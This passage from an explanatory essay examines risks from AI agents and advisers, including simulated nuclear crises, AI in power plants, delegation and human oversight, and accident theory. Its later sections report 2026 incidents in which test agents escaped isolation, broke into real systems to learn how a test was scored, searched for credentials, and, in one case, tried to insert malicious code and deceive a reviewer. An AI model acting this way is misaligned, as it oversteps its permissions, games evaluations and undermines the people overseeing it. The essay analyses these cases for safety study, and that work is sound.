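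All these failures happened in simulations, and applying them to a real war is conjecture. Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He expects models to influence decisions as advisers instead. A bad recommendation would then do harm only if a person acted on it, as happened with the advice about bromide. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to approve an adviser's proposals with little thought, but their simulations had no human decision-makers, so they couldn't measure how often this would happen.

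### Power plants and waterworks

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the flow of water through a dam or the speed of a turbine. A wrong command there could injure many people at once. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and hallucinations could give operators false information.

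The guidance doesn't report an accident caused by a language model, so its evidence of harm is expert conjecture. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and more specialised predictive models closer to the machines. It advises operators to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. It also advises them to limit what the AI controls without a human in the loop, and to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

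A person overseeing the system can still miss a fault. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Suppose a system checks 10,000 sensor readings a day and wrongly raises an alarm for one in 1,000, or ten a day. If a real fault occurs once in ten days, operators receive about 100 false alarms for each real fault and may stop investigating alarms carefully.

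The guidance is voluntary, so it does not prevent a company from letting a language model control a pump or valve directly. Safety regulations for a particular industry may prevent this.

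## Does greater competence make accidents rarer or larger?

A more competent model makes fewer errors per step, but people tend to respond by giving it longer tasks and wider permissions and checking less of its work. Accidents can therefore become rarer per step while the total damage grows.

The invented company that expected to lose $5,000 a month through its agents' errors switches to a model with one fifth the error rate, or one wrong call in 5,000. Encouraged by the results, it gives its agents ten times as many calls, or 100,000 a month. It also lets them delete more files and send more payments, which raises the irreversible share of wrong calls from one in 20 to three in 20. The agents now make 20 wrong calls a month, three of them irreversible. If the barriers still miss half of the irreversible errors, 1.5 a month get through, and at $20,000 each the expected monthly loss is $30,000.

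The loss per call has fallen from 50 cents to 30 cents, so the company may be better off if each call earns it more than 30 cents. Customers who bear part of the loss may not be better off. With the old workload and permissions, the new model would have cut the expected loss to $1,000. With the new workload and permissions, the expected loss would be $54,000 if the low error rate made staff less attentive, so that the barriers missed nine in ten irreversible errors.

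### What researchers have measured

The fall in errors is the best documented of these changes. Much of the data on delegation comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns by its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. A later Anthropic study reports that on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

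Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the difference may be because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Neither figure measures whether the agent did more or less damage.

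Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls made through its service for software developers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so complex work got less checking. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements from the calls and the surrounding text, without access to what the customers' other software did afterwards. The data are also a single snapshot, so the tripling in the example remains an assumption.

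According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and many stop paying close attention over time. A careful reader would also accept 93% of requests if that many were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users approve without reading. To measure attention, researchers would have to count how many harmful requests people approve, perhaps by planting some.

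Anthropic tested a program that approves actions in the user's place. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Older research on industrial automation gives reasons to expect people's attention to fall. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hardest part, watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. People can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they lose the skills they need to take over because they seldom practise them. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer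 makes the decisions because it is faster, no operator can check them in real time. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged a later, more general version of this idea, that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to deal with failures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find this trade-off. The higher rate of interruptions among experienced Claude Code users also suggests that skilled people can stay alert. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), so the rate doesn't show that they would catch a destructive command in time.

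The sociologist Charles Perrow studied whole systems rather than their operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly connected that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts. He used the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as his main example. If he is right, connecting an agent to more of a company's systems makes a large accident more likely even if the agent errs less often.

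Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that Perrow's theory applies to few accidents and doesn't fit even Three Mile Island. He attributed the meltdown to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. Perrow's explanation supports loosening the connections between a system's parts, for example by adding a delay before a deletion takes effect, while Hopkins's supports acting on early warnings.

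### Wrong guesses and wrong aims

An agent can do harm because it guessed wrong or because it competently did something it shouldn't have. Anthropic gives examples of both, adapted from a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job might have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error and began searching the computer's files for other credentials. This didn't require a wrong prediction, since any credential it found might have worked as expected. The agent at PocketOS seems to have done both, first searching for a key and then guessing what the deletion would affect.

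Better prediction reduces wrong guesses, but it can make an agent with a wrong aim more dangerous. Suppose a weak agent tries a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so it does harm in one task in 10,000. A stronger agent that tries the shortcut a tenth as often but succeeds half the time does harm in one task in 2,000.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the logs (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have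 attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. A wrong guess about the test therefore helped lead capable agents to pursue the wrong thing. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part.

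Perrow's and Hopkins's explanations both fit this case. The agents communicated through a connection that nobody had planned. But an OpenAI team had seen one agent using it in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know how significant these observations were.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on its model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the logs. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

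OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so at first they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. These cases therefore began with a false belief, and the models differed in what they did when evidence against it appeared:

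- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it is judging its own products. It also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

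The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It names the agent's persistence on a hard task as one cause. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

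The rates in these tests don't apply to ordinary use, because the models ran without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The incidents show that capable agents can turn a wrong aim into a real intrusion, but they aren't evidence that more capable models pursue wrong aims more often. Only one model stopped on its own, and it was the newest of Anthropic's three.

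### Would a pure predictor be safer?

Reinforcement learning had shaped the agents in all these incidents, so their behaviour is not evidence about a pure predictor. OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to that training. During a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the attack. The independent researchers did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

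A pure predictor would arguably be safer. Because log loss depends only on recorded text, training doesn't reward the model for changing the world, making its own predictions come true or finding out how a test is scored. Given an impossible task, it would often write that it was giving up, as people do and as the characters in *Simulators* would. OpenAI names the failure to give up as a key driver of the Hugging Face attack. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argued that carefully prompting a predictive model was the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

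The training text describes many people who pursue goals ruthlessly, including fraudsters, hackers and characters in novels about machines that escape, and a predictor can reproduce their behaviour. If the prompt describes a hacking contest, a good continuation is what a determined contestant would do. If the text contains hundreds of messages from agents planning an attack, a likely continuation is that another agent joins in. Hubinger and colleagues warned of a related danger, that a model asked to predict future text might predict what a dangerous AI system would write. A network trained without a reward for influencing the world may still do so, because networks can behave in ways that their training never specifically favoured.

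A pure predictor also lacks the later training that teaches models to refuse or stop. In the simulated crises described earlier, GPT-4's base model chose nuclear actions far more often than the post-trained models, although the comparison was inexact.

A pure predictor has no clear advantage in avoiding wrong guesses, such as an invented volume number. It is probably less likely to carry out a long, determined intrusion, but partly because current base models do badly at long tasks of any kind. If better prediction removed that weakness, it would also remove some of the safety. Reinforcement learning need not make models more ruthless. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
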